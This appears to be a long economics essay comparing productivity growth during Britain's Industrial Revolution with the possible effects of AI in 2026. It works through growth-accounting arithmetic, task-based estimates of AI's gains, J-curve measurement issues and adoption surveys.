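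Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, treats this method as the essence of the Industrial Revolution, so slow growth before 1830 is consistent with his account. Walker Hanlon, an economist at Northwestern University, uses a similar idea in a growth model. Standard models assume a fixed way of developing technologies, and the economy settles at a constant growth rate. When Hanlon adds a group of people who specialise in inventing, the economy moves to a faster growth path.

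The history of steam fits this account well, because engineers worked much harder on high-pressure engines once theory could explain why they saved coal. But scientific knowledge had not yet stopped inventors from pursuing hopeless projects such as perpetual motion machines. The account also explains why progress continued better than it explains why progress began, since the spinning jenny and the water frame owed much more to mechanical skill than to theory.

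Britain's later record fits less well with the idea that it had acquired a lasting method of invention. Crafts concludes in his survey of the productivity evidence that slow TFP growth from the 1870s shows how limited British technological capabilities still were. In a version of his growth accounts that allows for better education and for people moving into more skilled occupations, TFP growth falls from 1.02% a year in 1856–1873 to 0.10% in 1873–1913. In the United States, TFP growth rose from 0.4% a year in 1855–1890 to 1.3% in 1890–1905. Such a method, if Britain had one, did not guarantee lasting progress in Britain alone. The idea fits the industrial countries better as a group, because one could take the lead when another slowed down.

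### Could AI be another such method?

Crafts suggests that AI could start a fourth industrial revolution because it might make research more productive. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, had already distinguished this possibility from ordinary automation. A robot that welds car bodies makes car factories more efficient, whereas a system that finds patterns in data can help researchers in many fields. The paper found that research had shifted strongly towards applications of machine learning since 2009. This is good evidence that researchers found the technique useful, but it does not measure how much more they discovered.

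AI would first have to make up for the declining productivity of research. MIT Technology Review explains what the estimate of a halving every 13 years implies: spending on research has to double over that time just to keep progress going at the same speed. In the simplest version of the calculation:

**TFP growth = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher**

If TFP grows by 1% a year and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth falls to 0.5% after 13 years and 0.25% after 26. An AI system that doubled every researcher's productivity once would raise growth to 2%, but growth would fall back to 1% after 13 years. To hold growth at 2%, AI would have to keep raising research productivity by about 5.5% a year.

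A single large improvement in research tools would therefore give only a temporary boost. To match what Crafts sees in the Industrial Revolution, AI must keep getting better at research, or help researchers build tools that do. Crafts gives some reason to expect this in *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), a University of Sussex press release about his paper, where he remarks that machine-learning systems are designed to improve over time. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites theoretical work suggesting that growth from more productive research lasts longer than growth from automating the production of ordinary goods.

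Discoveries also have to be put to use. Mokyr's artisans were essential because a blueprint is useless if nobody can build or repair the machine. AI might design a new battery in a week, but a company would still have to test it and build a factory to make it. Crafts warned in 2021 that optimism about AI was no reason to neglect other influences on productivity, such as weakening competition in the United States.

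### An economy that needed less land

A second explanation for lasting growth draws on *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025). The paper estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 without using GDP. It relies mainly on real wages and population, which are among the best-recorded economic statistics for such a long period.

Their method relies on the effect of population on wages when the amount of land is fixed. Real wages rose when plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not risen, because otherwise the same number of people would have earned more.

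To turn this into numbers, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how strongly population affected wages. They used the Black Death as a natural experiment and compared the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down to their old level. They found that each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. In its simplest form, the calculation is then:

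**productivity growth = wage growth + (0.7 × population growth)**

For example, if the population grows by 10% and real wages do not change, productivity must have grown by about 7%, because wages would otherwise have fallen by that much.

They conclude that productivity did not grow before about 1600 and then began a sustained rise. The date is fairly uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth had begun is 60% by 1640 and 73% by 1680. The fuller versions also make 1600 the most likely date. That is more than a century and a half before the spinning jenny, which is consistent with Harley's finding that Britain was already fairly rich and industrial by the mid-eighteenth century.

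How much productivity growth sped up after 1810 depends heavily on the version of the model. The figures are average productivity growth per decade:

| What the model includes | From about 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and a fixed amount of land | 4% | 19% |
| The same, plus capital | 3% | 16% |
| The same, with land becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Its rates are about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, close to Crafts's TFP estimates for the same periods, although the two methods use largely different data. The uncertainty ranges, 1–4% and 3–8% per decade, overlap slightly. An earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3% per decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770, so the exact rates are less certain than the general pattern.

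The drop from 16% to 5% needs explaining, because the underlying wages and population are the same. The model relates output to land, capital and labour:

**output = productivity × land^a × capital^b × labour^(1 − a − b)**

The exponent *a* measures how much output depends on land, so 1% more land raises output by *a*%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that *a* fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. They infer the fall from rents. Labour and capital grew enormously after 1760, which should have made land scarce and very expensive, but rents rose only modestly.

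The fall in *a* makes a large difference to growth. If a country doubles its capital and labour on the same land, output rises by:

**2^(1 − 0.54) = 1.38, or 38%, when *a* is 0.54**

**2^(1 − 0.29) = 1.64, or 64%, when *a* is 0.29**

The economy could therefore grow much faster from adding people and machines alone. This change counts as productivity growth in the versions that keep *a* fixed, but is counted separately in the preferred version. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice between the two labels depends on how detailed a model one wants.

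They attribute the change mainly to coal, which supplied energy without taking up much land. Using Wrigley's figures, they show that England and Wales got 20 times as much energy from coal in 1850 as in 1700, while energy from all other sources less than doubled. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of the total.

### Why population growth did not use up the gains

Less dependence on land also helps to explain why higher incomes lasted. In the model, people who earn more have more surviving children, and the larger population eventually stops wages from rising. Productivity growth of a given speed can hold wages permanently above their old level, by an amount that depends on land:

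**logarithm of the wage gain = productivity growth per decade ÷ (*a* × response of population growth to income)**

In a version that allows for changes in the number of days people worked, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate the response at 0.09 and productivity growth at 3% per decade before 1800 and 6% afterwards. With *a* at 0.54 and productivity growth of 3%, wages would eventually settle at about 1.9 times their old level, compared with about ten times if *a* were 0.29 and growth were 6%. The fall in *a* or the faster growth alone would have raised wages to a little over three times their old level.

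These outcomes would take a long time to reach, because population responds to income very slowly. Before the Industrial Revolution, the population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses from a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues think this explains why earlier societies, such as Song China and the Dutch Republic, could prosper for a long time without escaping the limits that population growth placed on wages. Once their productivity stopped growing, population growth slowly pushed wages back down.

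The two explanations are compatible. New methods of invention explain why productivity kept growing, and less dependence on land explains why population growth did not cancel out the gains. But the second explanation has weaknesses. Steam engines were still a tiny part of the economy in 1830, so they cannot explain much of any change before then. Coal for heating and smelting did help, and Britain also relied on land abroad for raw cotton and food.

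The size of the effect is doubtful too. If every input were paid what it added to production, land's exponent of 0.54 would mean that landlords received 54% of national income, and labour's exponent of 0.23 would mean that workers received 23%. On Crafts's figures, landlords received a little over a fifth in 1770 and workers about 61%. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that the exponent exceeds land's true share if other inputs are poor substitutes for land. With a plausible adjustment, the simplest version of their model gives land a share of 46%, still about twice what landlords received. Crafts's figures do support the direction of the change, since rent's share fell to 15% by 1830.

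### From land to labour

Some writers on AI compare the role of land in Britain's industrialisation to that of labour today. Britain could not expand its supply of land, and growth accelerated when coal made land matter less. In a modern economy, labour is the hardest input to expand. Companies can build more factories and data centres, but the number of workers grows slowly or not at all. If AI systems could do people's work, output would no longer depend on the number of people, and growth could be far faster than any in the British record.

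The same arithmetic shows how complete the change would have to be. Suppose that labour has an exponent of 0.6 and that machines, buildings and AI systems all double while the number of workers stays the same. Output rises by 2^0.4 = 1.32, or 32%. If labour's exponent fell to 0.1, output would rise by 87%. Only at zero would output double as well, so that investors could go on expanding the economy without running short of workers. (This ignores land and raw materials, which could become scarce instead.)

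AI systems also depend on labour indirectly. An AI company might earn $100 million and pay only $10 million in wages. If it spends another $60 million on chips, buildings and electricity, and half of that goes to wages for the people who design the chips, put up the buildings and run the power stations, labour receives $40 million in total, four times the company's own wage bill. Growth would stop depending on labour only if AI took over work along the whole supply chain and AI services made up a large part of the economy.

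On this argument, labour's share of national income is the statistic to watch. It was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, and Kishtainy cites an explanation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines took over tasks from workers, which lowered labour's share, but new technology also created tasks that people did better than machines, such as those of engineers and telephone operators. Land's share had no comparable recovery in Britain. For labour's share to decline as land's did, AI would have to do most of the new tasks as well as the old ones.

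American figures show no clear sign of this so far. Labour's share of income has been drifting down since around 1970, long before current AI systems existed, and it can fall simply because companies with little competition make larger profits. Employees' pay and benefits still make up roughly half of all income earned in the country, so the economy still depends heavily on labour.

The British case shows that income shares can be a poor guide to such a change. Between 1770 and 1830, landlords' share of income fell by only about one percentage point per decade, and war and harvests would have obscured much of that decline. Labour's share could stay high while AI did more and more of the work. This would happen if people were hard to replace in the remaining tasks and became very well paid for doing them, which would be a sign that labour was still the bottleneck.

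Kishtainy doubts that AI will remove the bottleneck soon. He cites William Nordhaus, who tested for signs that the economy was approaching unlimited growth and found that most of the conditions were far from met. Much work is physical, and to replace it an AI system would have to cook eggs, cut hair and comfort small children. Nordhaus did this research before current AI models existed, but better software alone does not remove the need for physical work.

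### A break or part of a long acceleration?

Forecasters also disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a steady growth rate much faster than the one before. In 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which growth tends to accelerate continuously as the world economy gets larger, with random shocks. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, questioned that same year whether the historical data are good enough to support such a pattern.

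An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. If its growth rate doubles whenever its size does, the next doubling takes about 35 years, the one after that about 17.5, and so on. These periods add up to about 140 years, after which the economy would be infinitely large. That is impossible, so the acceleration must stop at some point, but growth could become extremely fast first.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) says that the Industrial Revolution appears almost perfectly on trend when world output is plotted against the time it takes to double. The organisation calls this a very crude analysis and takes no firm position. If the analysis is right, the long-run trend suggests that growth will get faster, and AI could bring this about.

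If the Industrial Revolution was a break from the trend, the trend is not a reason to expect growth to accelerate. AI Impacts suggests that a break would instead show that new technologies can sometimes change world economic growth by themselves. In Hanson's version, growth could jump again, possibly to a much faster rate, but should continue roughly as before until then.

British evidence cannot easily settle the dispute. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth rose from zero to 2% and then 5% per decade, but their model assumes that growth changes in steps. They fixed one change in 1810 and let the data choose the date of an earlier one, so a smooth acceleration would have produced similar results. Later growth is evidence against continuous acceleration, at least for individual countries. Incomes per person in Britain and Sweden have grown by around 1.5% a year over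 the past 200 years, and Britain's output per hour grew more slowly after 1873 than before and far more slowly after 2007 than in 1950–1973.

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) treats AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, whose effects would normally be gradual and uneven but could also prove revolutionary. If the Industrial Revolution was a break from earlier growth, then extending past growth trends cannot predict when the next acceleration will come. The timing depends on how far AI improves research and how much human labour the economy still needs.

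## What does the same arithmetic say about AI in 2026?

American productivity was still growing at the faster pace Syverson described in August 2026, according to the next official figures, published in November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. In the latest year, output per hour rose by 2.1%. These figures cover private nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of American GDP.

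Growth of 2.2% is faster than in the weak decade before it, but it only equals the average since 1947 and is well below the nearly 3% that Syverson gives for 1995–2004, when businesses adopted the internet.

Growth figures for single quarters vary too much, and are revised too much, to be useful. Quartz (2026) reported that annualised growth was only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, after the bureau revised its original estimate of 0.8%. The bureau then revised the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, and growth in the third quarter was 3.6%.

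Early in 2026 the economist Alex Imas thought that the productivity gains from AI that researchers had found in individual workplaces were not yet showing up in national data. In March he updated his essay, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, to say that a large upward revision to productivity did show signs of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that month that it had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. AI should reduce the hours needed to produce the same output, but so should any other improvement in efficiency.

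### Did AI cause the faster growth?

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the faster growth. Growth picked up in mid-2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points out that Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates during the recovery from the pandemic, which fits the dates better. Carollo and colleagues also favour older causes.

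AI could be contributing to the fast growth now, even if it had no part in starting it. By 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment figures, and firms were adopting AI tools faster. Syverson adds that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the fast growth lasts, presumably because the effect of a burst of job changes and new businesses should eventually fade.

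If AI caused the speed-up, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. To test this, Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked, which gives its contribution to national growth. He then calculated how much this contribution changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, and compared the change with the share of the sector's firms that had adopted AI by 2025, weighting firms by number of employees. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

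Productivity tended to accelerate more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be chance. This is largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be chance. Syverson describes dropping retail as living dangerously, and he is right to be wary, because with so few sectors, removing whichever one fits worst will usually make a pattern look stronger.

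Even a clear correlation would not prove causation. About half of the 2019–2025 period came before ChatGPT's release. Software companies and banks differ from building firms in many other ways, such as how easily their staff could work from home.

### What do the data centres add?

The most visible part of the AI boom is construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) reports that American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

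Imports explain most of the difference. When an American firm buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it again as an import. Furman assumed that the United States imports three-quarters of what the boom requires:

**1.3 − (0.75 × 1.3) = 0.3% of GDP**

The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom has added about as much to GDP, since people who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%, all of it through demand. Furman's estimate leaves out any efficiency gains from using AI, for which he finds the evidence "debatable and not large".

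The 0.3% is also a one-time increase in the level of GDP that has built up since mid-2024, so it has added only about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. Part of that came from higher employment, which raises output without raising output per hour. Construction therefore can't explain much of the rise in productivity growth.

Imported servers do become part of the capital stock, however, and can raise productivity once firms put them to use. The method that Crafts applied to steam engines gives a rough idea of how much. If the extra spending rose steadily from zero in mid-2024 to 1.3% of GDP, it came to about 1.5% of a year's GDP in total. Computers go out of date quickly, so suppose that they must earn 30% of their price each year to be worth buying. Their contribution is then:

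**0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45% of GDP, or 0.2 percentage points a year**

Steam contributed about 0.02 points a year in 1800–1830, a tenth of the American figure for AI. The American figure is probably too high, because data centres still under construction produce nothing, and because other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Still, investment in AI equipment is already far larger, relative to the economy, than investment in steam engines was in Britain sixty years after Watt's patent.

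### Is America speeding up more than Britain did?

American growth in output per hour has risen by 0.7 percentage points. British growth rose by 0.04 points between 1700–1760 and 1800–1830, from 0.25% a year to 0.29%. The American rise, whatever its cause, is larger than any between periods before 1830 in Crafts's account. The largest of those was 0.47 points, from −0.01% a year in 1760–1780 to 0.46% in 1780–1800.

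That statement depends on averaging British growth over twenty years or more. By Crafts's index, output per worker fell by about 0.2% a year in the 1810s and rose by about 0.7% a year in the 1820s. The Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, so the change may have had little to do with technology. The American acceleration has lasted only four years, or seven if counted from the end of 2019, and it also followed a major disruption.

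The starting rates also differ. An extra 0.7 points would have nearly quadrupled Britain's 0.25% growth, but it raised American growth by about half, back to a rate the country has often reached before. Shrinking land per worker also held Britain back. This matters less in America today, because land is a minor input and hours worked have grown by only 0.4% a year since 2019.

Revisions can change the American figure for a single quarter by 0.7 points, but the March revision and one new quarter together moved the average for the whole business cycle by only 0.2 points. The British figures are much less reliable, especially those for working hours. They are too imprecise to distinguish growth of 0.25% from 0.29%, so the safe conclusion is that British growth was slow both before and after the first mills.

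Britain's experience is usually cited to argue for patience when measured productivity growth is weak. Measured productivity growth in the United States is no longer weak, so it is more useful to ask how much of it AI could plausibly account for.

### Share of work times share of cost

Cotton could not lift British growth much because it was such a small part of the economy. AI affects some tasks in many industries, but the gain is calculated the same way, by multiplying the share of all work that AI affects by the share of that work's cost that AI saves.

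The best-known cautious estimate is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses four inputs:

- AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy, according to a study from 2023.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each of them.
- Labour accounts for 57% of what the tasks cost.

Multiplying these gives the gain in TFP:

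**0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7% over ten years**

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, well below even Britain's slow TFP growth in 1800–1830. If the estimate is right, AI can explain almost none of the recent American acceleration.

Two of the inputs now look dated. The 27% came from early experiments in which call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks used much weaker models than those of 2026. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm might have to pay for its own system to inspect, say, loaves of bread. A firm that wants help with reports or software can instead rent a general model and pay for what it uses.

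*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) has better evidence on the savings. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI and the rest had one of thirteen models. Pay per task was fixed, so people who finished sooner earned more per minute. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute than those without. Each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%.

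Merali put these results into Acemoglu's formula. He assumed that the models would keep improving, so that by the fifth year people with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as people without it, and he used that figure as the average for the decade. This gave a gain of about 20% over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

Much of that difference comes from how he did the sum. Merali entered the rise in productivity, 175%, where the formula needs the share of cost saved, which can never exceed 100%. Somebody who is 2.75 times as productive needs 1 ÷ 2.75 = 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%. He also left out the 23% and in effect assumed that firms would use AI for every task it could help with. Correcting only the saving gives:

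**0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 0.07, or 7% over ten years**

The formula works best for small changes. If people bought far more of these tasks as they became cheaper, keeping total spending on them the same, the gain would be about 12%.

With the models that Merali tested, productivity was 1.81 times as high, which means a saving of 45%. The results below use Acemoglu's figures for the tasks that AI could affect and for labour's share of cost, with varying values for the other two inputs.

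| Case | Share of those tasks done with AI | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Tested models, same use | 23% | 45% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| Tested models, wider use | 50% | 45% | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| Tested models, full use | 100% | 45% | 5.1% | 0.5 |
| Improved models, full use | 100% | 64% | 7.2% | 0.7 |

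The third and fourth rows fit the 2026 evidence best. Full use within ten years seems unlikely, but 23% is probably too low now that running a model costs so little compared with a professional's time. In these two rows, AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year. Crafts's estimates of all British TFP growth in 1800–1830 are 0.19% and 0.38% a year.

The 45% saving could be too high or too low. Merali's tasks were short and self-contained, while a real job includes meetings, interruptions and work that AI can't do. He found no clear gain on tasks that required several steps with other software, but his participants had only a chat window, without the tools that let AI agents carry out such steps themselves.

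People also limited the gains from better models. On analytical tasks, graders gave the best models' unaided answers more than 6 points out of 7, while people using AI averaged about 4.35 however good their model was. Some of them must have made good answers worse. A firm that learned when to leave a model's answers unchanged could gain more than these experiments suggest.

The 19.9% may be too low as well. It dates from 2023, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. If AI could affect twice as much work, every gain in the table would double. The formula also counts only cheaper production of existing goods and services. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that AI's benefits seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

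The same figures show how much work AI would already have to be doing to explain the American acceleration by itself. Four years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 2.8% higher. With a saving of 45%, people would have to use AI for about 6% of all the work they do:

**1 ÷ (1 − 0.06 × 0.45) = 1.028**

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If those firms employed 18% of workers, they would have to do a third of their work with AI to account for the whole acceleration. Adopters may be larger than average, which would lower that share, but Baslandze and colleagues describe most use as shallow. AI could easily explain part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

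### Could the figures be hiding AI's effect?

The discussion so far assumes that measured productivity is accurate. But standard accounts don't count training and reorganisation as investment, so they can understate productivity at first and overstate it later. Syverson calls this pattern the J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

In an invented example, a company has 100 employees, who each produce one unit of goods in the first year. In the second and third years, five of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods let everybody produce 10% more.

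| Year | Making goods | Reorganising | Measured output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

True output in the second and third years includes the reorganisation, valued at what the five people would otherwise have made. Measured output per worker falls by 5% in the second year, although nobody has become less productive. It then rises by 16% in the fourth year, while true output rises by only 10%. Both grow by the same amount over the whole period.

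Measured growth in the third year is correct. Constant spending on reorganisation makes the level of productivity look too low, but growth looks too slow only while that spending is increasing. If American firms raised their uncounted spending on AI by half a percent of GDP each year, measured growth would be about half a point too low.

Measured TFP has a second error. The reorganised company owns a valuable asset that standard accounts leave out. If ten worker-years of reorganisation have to earn a return of 20% a year, two of the ten extra units in the fourth year are the return on that asset, and the true TFP gain is only eight. Standard accounts count all ten as TFP growth.

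Syverson and his co-authors found that growth was understated for a decade or more with earlier technologies, which could add up to an error of more than 10%. Syverson thinks it is too early to say how far along the curve AI is. The J-curve predicts slow measured growth, but we would also expect slow measured growth if AI did very little. Evidence for hidden gains therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as records of how much time firms spend on retraining and redesign.

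British growth from 1760 to 1913 looks rather like a J-curve, with decades of slow growth followed by an acceleration, but uncounted investment cannot explain most of this pattern. Restoring the old estimate of growth after 1800 would make output in 1830 about 35% higher, and more than a quarter of that total would have had to be uncounted training and reorganisation. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only about half that share of workers, even in 1851.

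By Crafts's estimates, the small number of steam engines is enough to explain why steam's effect on growth was delayed. His accounts count the railways, which began the later acceleration, as investment.

A smaller J-curve is quite possible. Mill owners had to teach people to work with unfamiliar machines and to keep factory hours, and the accounts record little of that effort. If spending on this training had risen from nothing to 3% of output between 1800 and 1830, true growth would have been 0.1 percentage points a year higher than measured growth. That is tiny by American standards, but it is about a third of the growth in output per hour that Britain recorded in those years.

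## Does AI spread faster than steam, electricity and computers did?

AI has reached American workers faster than the personal computer did, and much faster than steam or electricity reached factories. But its users still do only a small part of their work with it. In his 2021 article on AI, Crafts found that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity, but that the effects of steam and electricity took a long time to appear. The table compares AI with all three, and its last column gives each technology's largest contribution to labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

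| Technology | First practical use | Wide use | Largest effect | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1712, Newcomen's engine; 1769, Watt's patent | About 1830, as much power as water | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Electricity (US) | 1882, Edison's New York power station | About 1920, half of factory power | 1920s | Roughly 0.6 |
| Computing (US) | 1951, UNIVAC; 1981, IBM's personal computer | Late 1990s, half of workers | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |
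| AI (US) | 2022, ChatGPT | 2026, 45% of workers | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Crafts put steam's delay at about 80 years, from Watt's patent to the middle of the nineteenth century, when its period of strongest contribution began. For electricity he gave about 40 years, from the first commercial power stations to the 1920s. A University of Sussex summary of his 2021 article starts that count with Thomas Edison's 1882 station.

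The sizes are only roughly comparable. The figures for steam and computing come from growth accounting and leave out most of what users gained by reorganising their work. The figure for electricity consists largely of such gains. It draws on the economic historian Paul David, who calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of a five-point rise in annual TFP growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, electricity's contribution was:

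**0.25 × 2.5 = 0.6 percentage points a year**

### Why electric motors needed new factories

David explained electricity's delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Owners placed machines where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work, and built several storeys to keep the shafts short.

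At first, most factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked. The large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest.

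A hypothetical factory shows why the layout mattered more than the fuel. Power makes up 3% of its costs and wages make up 50%. A new motor that cuts the power bill by a third saves 1% of total costs. A new layout that lets each worker make 20% more cuts the wage cost of each item by a sixth, which saves more than 8% of the total cost per item.

To get that second saving, an owner usually had to put up a new building. Old factories worked well enough to be worth keeping, so the new design spread first in industries that were expanding anyway. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such plants, and power companies had to make electricity cheaper. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison's station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

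### Were computers really late?

David wrote about motors because economists were puzzled by computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy). If computers were like motors, productivity had not yet risen because firms had bought the machines but not reorganised around them. The productivity boom of 1995–2004 seemed to confirm this explanation.

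The pattern in the growth accounts is less clear. Crafts compared steam with American computing, using estimates for computing by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Those estimates include software and telecommunications equipment. All figures are in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing equipment per hour of work | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
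| TFP growth in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from computing | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| All growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

These estimates imply that computing supplied half of American productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Growth was disappointing because everything else contributed so little. Crafts suggested that the true paradox might be that people had expected so much of computers. Even in 1974–1990, computers added more to growth each year than steam did at its peak.

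Part of that difference comes from measurement. American statisticians adjust the price of a computer for its speed and other qualities, whereas Crafts measured steam engines only by their horsepower. He estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution in 1996–2001 is still about four times as large as steam's at its peak.

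The same accounts give little support to the view that reorganisation caused the boom. TFP growth outside the computing industry slowed from 0.61% a year in 1991–1995 to 0.47% in 1996–2001. Almost all of the acceleration came from making better computers and buying more of them. Firms may have reorganised in ways that do not show up in the accounts, but the measured boom did not depend on it. Heavy investment in quickly improving equipment is therefore a second route to faster growth. By the rough calculation in the previous section, AI equipment now adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, half of what computing equipment added in 1974–1990.

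### From trying AI to working with it

Surveys of AI use in 2026 give very different answers because they count different things.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 |
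| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours that it saved | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

All of these numbers except the figure on businesses come from a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares of adults and workers who use AI, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for the past week and for hours.

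AI has gained users remarkably fast. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared it with earlier technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. They found that by late 2024, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and its overall use had grown faster than that of the computer or the internet. AI use at work is probably now ahead of computer use at the same stage. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about a quarter of American workers used a computer, including those at terminals connected to older, larger machines. AI reached 45% in three and a half years.

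The figure for businesses is lower, mostly because the typical business is tiny and the Census Bureau counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. Allen points out in his Federal Reserve note on AI adoption that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs. These larger firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the bureau's data that 40.7% of them were using it by early October.

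*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms employed 32% of workers, so the adoption rate is much higher when firms are weighted by employment. A November 2025 survey of executives put the share of workers at firms using AI at 78%. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may leave out minor uses.

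FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports an even higher rate for firms, with more than half paying for an AI product in September. That figure comes from the spending records of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, so it describes Ramp's customers better than American business in general. It also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

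Changes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use make the trend harder to follow. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. On that question the share was 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) and 10% two years later. The bureau then asked whether a firm used AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. In manufacturing the new wording more than doubled the reported rate. Since then the national rate has risen to 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the official series. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the answers.

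### Why so many users do so little with it

A survey counts someone as a user whether they ask AI one question in a week or work with it all day. Suppose an office matches the national averages and has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week. About 39 of them use AI in a given week. Of the office's 4,000 working hours, 252 involve AI, which is a little over six hours per user. The users save 88 hours, or just over two hours each.

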